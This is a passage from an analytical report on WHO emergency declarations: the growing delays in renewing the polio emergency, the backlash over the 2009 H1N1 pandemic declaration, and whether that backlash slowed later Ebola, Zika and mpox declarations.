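| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 103 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 44 |

WHO has usually been faster in other emergencies. It published its decision to continue the COVID-19 emergency three days after the committee met in January 2023, and it announced the first mpox emergency two days after the committee met in July 2022. In the current Ebola emergency, it issued its recommendations three days after the committee first met. Polio's own record in 2023 is a fairer comparison, because new emergencies get faster treatment than routine renewals. The delays have grown at least fourfold since then.

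Deciding on an extension usually takes longer than publishing the statement. After the committee's October 2025 meeting, the Director-General's extension took effect on 10 November, a day before the statement appeared. The next extension took effect on 1 March 2026, three days before publication. Both times, the Director-General's decision came more than five weeks after the committee met.

The 45th meeting may be an exception. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative gives the effective date of that three-month extension as "May 2026", without a day. If this is right, the Director-General acted promptly, but WHO did not publish the details until 25 August, when the extension had either ended or had less than a week left. But the Initiative may have repeated the month of the meeting, and The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reported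 the August announcement as a new three-month extension.

On either reading, the recommendations seem to have lapsed at times. Each extension lasts up to three months, so the one that began on 10 November 2025 ran until 10 February 2026. The next began 19 days later, on 1 March, and ran until 1 June. The committee's 46th meeting was on 30 September, four months after that. There was only one extension in between, which was too short to cover those four months whenever it began.

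The same problem arose in 2025. The extension after the 41st meeting took effect on 9 April, according to WHO's statement on that meeting (2025), and so ended on 9 July. The extension after the 43rd began on 10 November, so one extension again had to cover the four months between them. Counting all three gaps, the advice was out of force for at least 80 days between April 2025 and September 2026, unless WHO made other extensions that it did not announce. WHO described each decision as an extension, which implies there was no break.

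The emergency continued throughout, and there is no sign that any government relaxed its travel rules during the gaps. Governments may follow the advice out of habit, without checking whether it is formally in force, or the countries that ignore it may have had nothing to relax.

Delays in updating WHO's list still have practical consequences. Laboratories confirmed the wild virus in Hamburg on 10 November 2025, but the list did not include it until 4 March 2026, so a clinic relying on the list would have been nearly four months behind.

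### What the statements reveal

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (*BMC Public Health*, 2025) is the broadest study of how WHO explains its decisions. It covers all 101 Emergency Committee statements from April 2009 to November 2023, which came from ten committees, seven of which dealt with events that became emergencies. One researcher coded the statements by hand, without preset categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes.

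The polio committee held its 36th meeting in August 2023 and its 37th that December, so about 36 of the 101 statements were probably about polio, more than about any other disease. Yet the study's main examples of inconsistency involve other diseases. The H1N1 committee did not call the event "extraordinary" when it supported declaring an emergency, but when it supported ending the emergency, it gave as a reason that the event was no longer extraordinary. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo called that outbreak extraordinary but still advised against declaring an emergency.

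The researchers found that committees had twice used global attention as a reason. In 2019 the Ebola committee wanted the world "to take notice", and in January 2023 the COVID-19 committee wanted to keep attention on that disease. Attention is not one of the criteria in the IHR. The polio committee's worry that ending the emergency would send the wrong message is a similar reason, and it is not among the criteria either.

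The statements have also grown longer, from an average of 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the last polio statement in the sample had about 3,500. WHO therefore now explains more, but the extra length may make it harder for officials to find what has changed.

Recent polio statements contain small signs that issuing them has become routine. One list in the October 2025 statement is supposedly based on data available on 4 June, but it includes detections from July and August. The January 2026 statement repeats almost the same account of type 2 transmission in Africa twice in a row. These editing errors do not show that the committee's scientific review was careless.

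The study cannot show whether recipients responded less over the years, because it covers only what WHO published, not what ministries did with it.

### Less attention, or fewer cases?

There seems to be no published count of news stories or internet searches about the polio emergency. *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* says that, "unbeknown to many", polio was still an international emergency, but this is one expert's impression. Some coverage continues, at least in the countries most affected. LatestLY ran an agency report on the 2025 renewal, *WHO Extends Global Travel Restrictions on Pakistan over Polio Concerns*, which treated it mainly as a restriction on Pakistani travellers.

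Even a steep fall in news coverage would be hard to interpret, because wild polio cases are far below their 2014 level, and people can sensibly pay less attention to a smaller danger without being tired of the declaration. A better test would compare years with similar numbers of cases, such as 2018 and 2022. Location would still complicate the comparison, because vaccine-derived virus was found in Britain and the United States in 2022, which was bound to attract Western reporters.

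Falling cases do not explain WHO's own delays, which lengthened in 2024, when wild cases rose sharply. If urgency had depended only on the case count, WHO would have sped up.

The slowdown may have other causes. WHO has been short of money, and since September 2025 its committees have also had to consider whether each event is a pandemic emergency, though that duty came too late to explain why the slowdown began in 2024. A more obvious possible reason for the 103-day delay is that the Director-General declared the Ebola emergency three days after the polio committee met. Putting Ebola first was reasonable, but it suggests that WHO no longer treats a polio renewal as urgent when its staff are needed elsewhere, even though both events have the same legal status.

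### Should polio keep the status?

The case for moving polio to another status, such as one based on standing recommendations, is that people no longer treat it as an emergency. WHO takes weeks or months to renew the declaration, and the listed countries disregard much of the advice. Keeping the declaration may also lead governments to think that an international emergency can be routine, a concern the committee acknowledged in 2018.

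Defenders argue that the status still has practical effects. In May 2023, just after polio became the only international emergency in force, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative said the status allowed a faster response, emergency funding and the vaccination of travellers. It also gives WHO a legal basis for asking countries to check travellers' vaccination certificates, and it brings affected governments before an expert committee several times a year.

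The regular review is useful, but it has become less frequent. The Director-General originally asked the committee to reassess the situation every three months, but in 2026 the gaps between its meetings were four months and then four and a half. The legal argument is also limited, because India's entry rule shows that governments can demand vaccination without an emergency declaration.

The argument about pressure is strongest for Pakistan. About 87% of the estimated cost of vaccinating travellers arose there, while much of the benefit went to countries that might otherwise have had outbreaks. This gives Pakistan's government little reason of its own to vaccinate travellers, so outside pressure could matter a great deal. Nobody knows whether Pakistan would continue without an international emergency, and WHO could find out only by ending the emergency.

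## Why did the 2009 H1N1 declaration provoke a backlash?

The H1N1 emergency lasted about a tenth as long as the polio emergency has so far, but parliamentarians, journalists and WHO investigated it. The backlash came mainly from a mismatch between what WHO declared and what governments had prepared for. WHO declared a pandemic because a new virus was spreading widely, while many governments had made plans and signed vaccine contracts for a pandemic that would kill many people. Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment, so the response looked excessive. WHO's secrecy about its advisers then led critics to suspect a hidden motive.

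### Two alerts for one virus

By 24 April 2009 Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases of a respiratory disease, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. Laboratories in Canada and the United States had just shown that Mexican patients and two children in California had the same new influenza virus. This account comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. On 25 April the first IHR Emergency Committee met by teleconference, and Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC the same day.

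Alongside the PHEIC, WHO used a scale of six pandemic phases, which came from its influenza guidance, not the IHR. The higher phases measured how far a new virus had spread between people. WHO moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 on 29 April. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 laboratory-confirmed cases. Chan declared Phase 6 on 11 June, on the unanimous advice of the Emergency Committee.

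Later accounts sometimes merge the two alerts. In *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, Broberg (2020) says the April declaration drew the criticism for causing unnecessary fear. The 2010 inquiries, however, were mostly about Phase 6.

WHO tried to explain the difference between spread and severity. Two days before the pandemic declaration, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official leading the response, told reporters that Phase 6 would not mean people were getting sicker. Chan then described the pandemic as moderate and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms. But WHO had never defined "mild" or "moderate", and it used these words both for individual illness and for the pandemic as a whole. It was also asking people to understand that the top step of a six-step scale referred only to geographic spread, which was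 a lot to expect.

### The vaccine orders

Phase 6 had financial consequences regardless of the pandemic's severity. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, some in 2006 and 2007 after the bird flu scare. The contracts would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic, as the British parliamentarian Paul Flynn (2010) explained in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, his report for the Council of Europe.

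Governments had to order vaccine in mid-2009, when the severity of the pandemic was still very uncertain. The first doses arrived about five months later, and supplies were small because the vaccine strains grew poorly in chicken eggs. By the time there was plenty of vaccine, public interest had faded in some countries. Tests had also shown that one dose was usually enough, although governments had planned for two.

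France became the critics' main example. It ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million, but only 5.7 million people had received the vaccine by March 2010. The final bill was €365 million, and 25 million unused doses were due to expire at the end of the year. In December 2009 France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and Ireland all reported that only about 10% of their people had been vaccinated. Poland had bought no large stock. Its health minister objected to prices two to three times those of seasonal vaccine and to a demand that the government accept responsibility for side effects.

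The vaccine surplus was a problem in wealthy countries. Many other populations had little or no vaccine throughout the pandemic, although WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries.

WHO kept Phase 6 in place for fourteen months. In early June 2010, the Emergency Committee thought the most intense period had probably passed in many places but that it was too early to end Phase 6. On 10 August, Chan ended both the PHEIC and the pandemic phase. By then, more than 214 countries and territories had confirmed cases.

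### Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and former member of the Council of Europe's assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had just lowered the threshold. WHO replied that its basic definition had never changed. The confusion arose partly because WHO revised two texts that spring. It published revised preparedness guidance on 25 April and changed a description of pandemics on its website on 4 and 5 May.

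| Text | How it treated severity |
|---|---|
| 1999 preparedness plan | WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus had spread to several countries and serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population |
| 2005 preparedness plan | Severity was one possible factor in choosing between Phases 3, 4 and 5; Phase 6 meant increased and sustained transmission |
| April 2009 guidance | Phase 6 depended on spread alone; WHO would assess severity separately |
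| Website before the change | Pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" |
| Website after the change | Pandemics could be mild or severe |

Flynn saw this as clear evidence that WHO had dropped severity as a criterion. The Fineberg committee disagreed, finding that none of the three guidance documents had made severity a required part of the definition and that WHO had been working on the 2009 wording long before the virus appeared. Experts had discussed how to handle severity at two WHO consultations in April and May 2008.

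The committee's reading of the 1999 plan is generous, because the plan mentions serious illness and death in its sentence on when WHO would declare a pandemic. Wodarg's claim is still probably wrong, because the 2005 plan, in force until April 2009, had no severity condition for Phase 6. H1N1 might well have met the 1999 condition too, since that required serious disease in only one part of the population and the virus was killing unusually young people.

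WHO's conduct made the accusation easy to believe. It changed the definition on its website during the outbreak without noting the change, and a spokeswoman later said the old definition had been an error. The Fineberg committee concluded that WHO had invited suspicion of a "surreptitious shift in definition" and then made matters worse by being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion.

### The Flynn report and the Assembly's vote

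The political inquiry began in December 2009, when Wodarg proposed a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of members from 47 national parliaments that is separate from the European Union, appointed Flynn to investigate. He published his report in June 2010 after two public hearings and a visit to WHO.

Flynn's main charges were that WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic, that governments had wasted large sums as a result, that WHO was hiding the names and interests of its Emergency Committee members, and that the drug industry might have influenced its decisions. He also feared that a fall in public confidence could be disastrous in a worse pandemic.

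The charge of secrecy was the best supported. WHO had refused to publish the names of the committee's members, although it did publish those of its standing vaccine advisers. WHO said it was protecting the committee from outside pressure, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether members had a financial interest in their advice.

The evidence that WHO had exaggerated the threat was mixed. British officials had warned of about 65,000 deaths, and by January 2010 the country had recorded 360. But that forecast was not WHO's, and Chan had called the pandemic moderate from the day she declared it. WHO was more open to criticism for failing to adjust later. Klaus Stöhr, who had run its pandemic planning until 2007, said WHO had missed signs from the southern hemisphere in the summer of 2009 that the virus was relatively mild. Fukuda answered that officials had to act under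 great uncertainty and that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little.

Flynn showed that companies had a motive to influence decisions, but not that they had done so. He cited a JP Morgan estimate that manufacturers would make $7–10 billion in profit from the vaccines. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, used the same figure in its editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*. The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, later conceded to the Fineberg committee that some of the editorial's calculations of manufacturers' earnings were too high, as Mara (2010) reported in *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*.

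The Assembly adopted its resolution on 24 June 2010 by 60 votes to one, with one abstention. PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) presents the result as an endorsement of the report's conclusions, including the "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had overrated the danger. However, fewer than one in five of the Assembly's 318 members took part in the vote.

### The *BMJ* investigation

On 4 June, the day a committee of the Assembly approved Flynn's report, the *BMJ* published an investigation into WHO's advisers. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) dealt mainly with guidance WHO issued in 2004, which advised countries considering antiviral drugs for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy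 at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other sections, had also received money from drug companies.

The three men had not hidden these ties. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals, and all three indicated that WHO required declarations from people attending its meetings. WHO was at fault because it published the guidance without this information and refused to release the declarations when the journalists asked for them.

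Cohen and Carter also reported doubts about the drugs. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration had voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, a rival to oseltamivir, but the agency's managers approved it. A former agency statistician said the managers wanted something available in case of a pandemic.

The journalists reported much less about the decisions of 2009. They identified three members of the secret Emergency Committee. One, Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline that year. The other two had no personal conflict, although one worked for a British institute that tested vaccines and dealt closely with manufacturers. None of this showed that a payment had changed the committee's advice.

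In CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), the American epidemiologist Michael Osterholm argued that so few researchers specialised in influenza antivirals that WHO could not exclude everyone who had worked with industry without losing most of the expertise. This is a good reason to consult such people, but it does not justify concealing who pays them.

### What the Fineberg committee concluded

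WHO announced its own review in January 2010. At first the review committee seemed too close to the people it was judging. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts WHO used for Emergency Committees, and one was the chair of the H1N1 Emergency Committee. He and another member later withdrew.

The Fineberg committee reported in 2011 that it found "no evidence of malfeasance". It rejected the claim that WHO had rushed to Phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers, and found that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The committee had interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives and had access to internal documents. These methods could have exposed direct pressure, but they are less suited to detecting indirect influence, such as assumptions shared by experts and companies that had worked together for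 years.

The committee also defended WHO's early view of the danger, arguing that critics should judge it by what was known at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many of the patients were young. As late as August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of US deaths.

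This defence works well for the spring of 2009, when governments had to decide on vaccines. It is incomplete, though, because hospital patients are by definition the sickest, and WHO itself had noted on 11 May that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in healthy people outside Mexico. The principle also does little to justify keeping the highest alert into the summer of 2010, when far more was known.

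The committee's criticisms of WHO overlapped with Flynn's more than its headline finding suggests:

- WHO had no consistent and understandable measure of severity.
- The phase structure was needlessly complex, with more phases than distinct responses.
- Keeping the Emergency Committee's names secret fed suspicion, and WHO was slow to deal with possible conflicts of interest. Five members and an adviser had declared some, though WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.
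- Chan consulted only three members of the committee before the move to Phase 5.
- WHO stopped its routine press conferences after declaring Phase 6, just when it most needed to explain what the phase meant.
- It failed to accept fair criticism, and it answered attacks on its integrity too weakly.

WHO published the names and interests of the Emergency Committee's members in August 2010, when the emergency ended. Flynn welcomed this but still said in a statement from PACE (2010) that the experts "got it wrong" in their advice.

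### Was it a false alarm?

By 31 August 2010 WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths. This was far fewer than people had feared, which helped convince critics that the alarm had been false. But the count is a poor measure of the pandemic, because most influenza deaths are never confirmed by a test. Some victims die of a later bacterial infection, or of a heart or lung condition that influenza made worse.

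In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) therefore estimated the deaths statistically. They compared deaths with detections of the virus in 20 countries with about 35% of the world's population, and separated the deaths linked to the pandemic from the normal seasonal pattern. They then projected the results to other countries using indicators such as age structure, income and the number of doctors. Their global total was 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, according to a table in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*. That is roughly seven to eleven times the laboratory-confirmed count, which covers a longer period.

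The estimate is conservative in that it includes only deaths from respiratory causes. It is also uncertain, because the first step included only one African country, South Africa, and none from WHO's South-East Asia or Eastern Mediterranean regions. The figures for much of the poorer world are therefore projections. WHO paid for the study, but an earlier team had reached a comparable total by a different method.

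The death count also doesn't show how young the victims were. Influenza killed about 36,000 Americans in an average winter, compared with an official estimate of 12,000 for the pandemic up to February 2010. By that count the pandemic was milder than ordinary influenza, as Flynn said. But in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010) put the average age at death at 37, compared with 76 for seasonal influenza. To estimate the years of life lost, they multiplied the deaths in each age group by the years those people could have expected to live.

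| Measure | Place and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths | World, to 31 August 2010 | 18,449 |
| Modelled respiratory deaths | World, April to December 2009 | 123,000–203,000 |
| Modelled deaths | United States, May to December 2009 | 7,500–44,100 |
| Years of life lost | United States, May to December 2009 | 334,000–1,973,000 |

The lower part of the range of US estimates for life-years lost matches a typical season of H3N2, the most virulent seasonal type, and the upper part matches the 1968 influenza pandemic. The 1918 pandemic's toll was roughly thirty times the upper figure. The upper figure may be too high because it includes deaths from all causes but assumes that the victims were as young as those with laboratory-confirmed infections. People who died of heart disease after influenza were probably older.

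WHO warned of international spread when it declared a PHEIC, and it announced a pandemic when it moved to Phase 6. Both happened, so "false alarm" is the wrong description of what WHO declared. But the catastrophe that many governments had planned for, and that WHO's own website had led readers to expect, did not happen.

The phrase fits Europe's experience better. Simonsen and colleagues found that the pandemic hit the Americas hard and largely spared Europe. They report a statistical test for eight countries in WHO's European region. In seven of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, they could not detect a significant link between the virus and deaths, while in Mexico and the United States the link was very clear. European taxpayers had paid for large vaccine stocks and saw little of the danger, which helps explain why the political backlash was centred in Europe.

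### What happened to trust and vaccination

Critics and defenders of WHO agreed that the affair was damaging public confidence. Godlee told the Assembly's committee that WHO's credibility had been "seriously damaged", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010). The French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, blamed the critics, saying their "smear campaign" had made people see the vaccine as a risk. Neither supported the claim with surveys comparing trust before and after the controversy.

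The vaccination figures cannot fill this gap. Uptake was already low, at about 10%, in December 2009, before the Assembly's first hearing in January 2010 and six months before the Flynn and *BMJ* reports, so those inquiries cannot have caused it. According to Flynn, doubts about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness reduced demand, and the unused doses then made the spending look wasteful. Some doctors had warned against excessive vaccination from the summer of 2009, so public criticism may have played a part. But the vaccine also arrived late, after many people had seen that the illness was usually mild, and national totals don't show how much each factor reduced uptake.

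The backlash cannot explain why governments ignored WHO's advice on trade. Several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada early in the emergency, although international organisations had said pork was safe.

The longer-term evidence is also indirect. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* (Bourrier and Deml, 2022) reviews mainly social science writing on pandemic planning. It concludes that criticism of the H1N1 response, "pandemic fatigue" and budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis all help explain why countries were poorly prepared for COVID-19. The review did not measure trust or vaccination, and budget cuts could have weakened preparedness even if nobody had criticised WHO.

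### The reforms

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly urged governments to support all 15 of the Fineberg committee's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. Three dealt directly with the causes of the backlash. The committee recommended that WHO disclose the names and interests of Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them, reduce the number of pandemic phases, and measure the severity of every influenza epidemic so that it has a tested method ready for the next pandemic.

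WHO has acted on all three. It now publishes the names of Emergency Committee members during an emergency. In interim guidance in 2013, it cut the phases to four and told countries to base their response on their own risk assessments rather than on the global phase. Since 2017 it has also had a separate framework for assessing severity, which covers how easily influenza spreads, how serious the illness is and how much it burdens society.

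Separating severity from spread removes much of the confusion of 2009, but it does not tell governments any sooner how severe a pandemic will be. The Fineberg committee accepted that severity is hardest to estimate early in an outbreak, when governments have to order vaccine. Governments may therefore again have to buy doses that they turn out not to need.

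## Did the backlash delay or weaken later declarations?

The H1N1 backlash may have made WHO slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, but the evidence is circumstantial, and leaked messages from the time are more direct evidence of other causes. WHO has since declared several emergencies quickly, one of them against the advice of most of its experts. It is even harder to show that governments took later declarations less seriously because of H1N1. Many governments did too little after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. But when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic six weeks later, using the same word that had caused the trouble in 2009, people in at least some countries changed their behaviour.

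After a backlash, WHO may hesitate to declare an emergency for fear of another embarrassment, or governments and the public may ignore the emergencies it does declare. A late declaration may still work, but declaring sooner will not help if governments have stopped listening. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from outside because both lead to a weak response in the first months of an outbreak.

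### The delay over Ebola in 2014

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and its staff soon began warning headquarters. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, reported that many workers at a leading Guinean hospital had been exposed to the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked in capital letters for support. *Emails*, an Associated Press investigation published in March 2015, drew on his message and other internal documents.

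By early June the epidemic was the deadliest Ebola outbreak on record. On 4 June senior staff in Africa raised the idea of declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, replied the next day that she saw this as "a last resort" and that other diplomatic means might be more efficient. On 10 June Chan received a memo with warnings that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, and that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

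Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, 65 days after the staff in Africa had suggested it. Ebola had killed nearly 1,000 people by then. A week earlier Joanne Liu, the international president of Doctors Without Borders, had told Chan in person that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, according to CTV News. The CDC was therefore treating Ebola as an emergency a month before WHO did, although opening an operations centre has fewer diplomatic consequences than declaring a PHEIC.

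It is unclear how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. After August the United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, Cuba sent more than 400 health workers, and Britain, France and China sent or pledged help. CIDRAP reported that the UN Security Council met on Ebola about a month after the declaration and backed a special mission. But Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, told the Associated Press that the overall response had slowed after the declaration and that nobody could say what an earlier one would have done. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO scientist, thought this reasoning contradictory, because WHO would have no reason to make declarations that do not help.

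### Was H1N1 the reason?

An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former chief executive of Oxfam GB, reviewed WHO's response to Ebola and in July 2015 called the delays "significant and unjustifiable". It linked them partly to the criticism that WHO had been alarmist over H1N1. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on the outbreak in Liberia, argues that WHO had been moving away from practical disease control towards setting guidelines since 2006. According to the paper, WHO's overreaction to H1N1 sped up this shift, which led to its hesitation over Ebola.

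The explanation is plausible partly because some of the same people were in charge during both emergencies. Chan had declared the H1N1 emergency and then faced more than a year of inquiries. Keiji Fukuda, who had led the H1N1 response, was her assistant director-general for health security when she declared the Ebola emergency. Anyone in their position might have wanted stronger evidence before declaring another emergency.

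But none of the reasons the Associated Press reported from the messages concerns H1N1. Officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected West African countries, harm their mining interests, and restrict the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca that October. The H1N1 critics had instead accused WHO of exaggerating a danger and wasting money in Europe.

WHO was also short of money and staff. Its member states had held their contributions steady for years, which reduced its purchasing power, and it had cut its Africa office severely between 2011 and 2013. At a meeting on 2 June 2014, a senior scientist warned that the agency was "overwhelmed". It was dealing with polio, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and several humanitarian crises at the same time. This strain helps explain why WHO was slow to send people to West Africa, but it explains the late declaration less well,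 because an Emergency Committee can meet by teleconference.

WHO denied that politics had played any part. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, told reporters that people had misinterpreted the leaked documents, according to CTV News. According to WHO's internal talking points, West Africa's borders were so porous that spread among three neighbouring countries was not enough to justify a declaration, and WHO had needed to see whether countries without such constant cross-border movement were at risk. Harris said WHO saw evidence of that risk only in July, when a sick passenger from Liberia arrived in Nigeria.

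This defence does not fit the IHR well, because their definition of an emergency makes no exception for neighbours with open borders. The denial of any political influence is also hard to reconcile with a memo warning the Director-General about a "hostile act". Still, the messages show only what officials told one another and Chan, and she may have had different reasons for waiting.

The polio emergency also counts against the H1N1 explanation. Chan declared it only a month before her staff resisted declaring one for Ebola, so the backlash had not made her unwilling to declare emergencies in general. But polio was a safer choice because WHO already had a vaccine and a long-running campaign against the disease. The backlash could have made her cautious only about new outbreaks that might fade by themselves.

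The reported messages do not mention H1N1, but this does not rule out its influence. Officials rarely write down that they are afraid of looking foolish, and an organisation accused of declaring too readily might be expected to call a declaration a "last resort". H1N1 may have added to the hesitation, but there is direct written evidence only for fear of how the affected governments would react.

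### A comparison of three delays

Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the delays over H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika, separating the time it took to detect each outbreak from the time it then took to mobilise an international response. Slow political mobilisation accounted for almost twice as much delay as poor surveillance, according to York University, where Hoffman is a professor.

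Severity did not explain the differences. H1N1 was the least severe of the three but got the fastest response. WHO declared an emergency when only three countries had H1N1 infections, whereas Zika had reached 21 countries before its declaration. The researchers also found that all three declarations came within days of the first infections among US citizens, and suggested that a global response may happen only when Americans are directly affected.

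The fastest declaration was the only one that came before the backlash, which is consistent with the backlash having slowed WHO down, but three outbreaks of very different diseases cannot show that it did. Influenza spreads through the air, and North American laboratories identified the new virus quickly. Ebola began in a poor region with weak health services. WHO could have reacted faster to H1N1 for those reasons alone.

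Infections among US citizens are not necessary for WHO to declare an emergency, though they may have created pressure to do so in 2014. WHO declared the polio emergency, which Hoffman and Silverberg did not include, because of spread in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. In 2019 it declared an emergency over Ebola in eastern Congo after a case in the city of Goma. When it declared the current Ebola emergency, its statement listed no American patient, though an American working in Congo tested positive three days later.

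### Later decisions as a test

WHO's response to Zika suggests that the H1N1 backlash did not make it lastingly timid. On 1 February 2016, less than eighteen months after the Ebola declaration, Chan declared an emergency over clusters of microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads, and other neurological disorders. Researchers only suspected at the time that the Zika virus was responsible, and WHO did not report a scientific consensus until April. If Chan's main fear had been another false alarm, she would probably have waited for the evidence.

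In 2016, Chan also had reason to avoid another slow response like the one to Ebola, which critics had attacked more recently than WHO's alleged overreaction to H1N1. Criticism can push in either direction, so a quick declaration over Zika does not prove that the H1N1 backlash had no effect in 2014.

WHO's longest delay came later, under Chan's successor, Tedros. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compares six Ebola outbreaks and finds that the longest wait between detection and a PHEIC was in the outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018. The West African outbreak had the second-longest wait.

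| Ebola outbreak | Officials confirmed it | WHO declared a PHEIC | Approximate gap | Reported deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 4½ months | Nearly 1,000 |
| Eastern Congo | August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 11½ months | More than 1,400 |
| Congo and Uganda, Bundibugyo virus | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | About 80, nearly all unconfirmed |

The committee on eastern Congo advised against declaring an emergency three times. In October 2018 it said that WHO should not declare one "at this time". In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in a declaration. By June the virus had crossed into Uganda and more than 1,400 people had died, but the committee found that the outbreak was an emergency for Congo and the region and did not meet all the conditions for an international one. It changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city of about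 a million people with an international airport.

The committee was supposed to judge whether the event met the definition in the IHR. Instead, as the phrase "no added benefit" shows, it weighed what a declaration would achieve, which is not one of the IHR criteria. One could read this as a sign of decay, with the experts no longer believing that a declaration would bring more help.

But WHO's leaders gave different reasons, according to *Pull the Alarm* (2020), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. They insisted that money was not the problem, so a declaration was unlikely to rally much support, and Tedros feared it might harm Congo's trade and travel. A PHEIC could not have hurt Congo's economy if governments no longer paid attention to it. In both 2014 and 2019, officials held back partly because they expected other countries to react too strongly. That is close to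 the opposite of declaration fatigue, although officials also doubted that a declaration would bring the reaction they wanted.

The mpox decision of July 2022 is better evidence against a lasting fear of false alarms. Tedros declared an emergency even though the committee had opposed it by nine votes to six. The outbreak had caused few deaths, so WHO risked being accused again of exaggerating a mild disease. Tedros could have cited the vote to avoid that risk. The episode suggests that any reluctance was by then stronger among the advisers than at the top of WHO, but the vote alone does not show whether the nine were thinking of H1N1 or judged that the outbreak did not meet the definition.

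In May 2026 Tedros moved faster still. WHO first heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May, waited for laboratory confirmation, and announced the outbreak on 15 May. Tedros declared the emergency two days later. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening an Emergency Committee, and he cited the need for urgent action. The committee later agreed.

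The contrast with 2014 may have more to do with the affected governments than with WHO's confidence, because it is much easier to declare an emergency quickly when the countries concerned do not object. In 2014 officials thought that merely convening a committee might offend West African governments. In 2026 Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda first, then publicly thanked both governments for their cooperation. Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

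A fast declaration did not make up for late detection. When officials confirmed the outbreak, it was already about five times as large as the West African outbreak had been when WHO announced it. In August the committee described the epidemic's continued growth in Congo as "of grave concern" (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). By mid-November the virus was spreading in 48 of Congo's health zones, and WHO considered worsening insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. That the epidemic kept growing despite a fast declaration makes it harder to blame the death toll of 2014 on the late declaration alone.

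### Did people trust WHO less?

The evidence so far concerns WHO's own behaviour, but there is also some survey evidence on public trust during the H1N1 pandemic. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swiss study that tracked trust in institutions from the start of the outbreak until a year later. Trust fell in almost every institution, with particularly large falls for WHO and the drug industry.

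Those were the two main targets of the backlash, so the result fits the claim that the backlash damaged WHO's reputation. But trust in both was relatively high to begin with, so it had more room to fall. The study also covered only one country and did not test whether people who had lost trust in WHO were less likely to act on its next warning.

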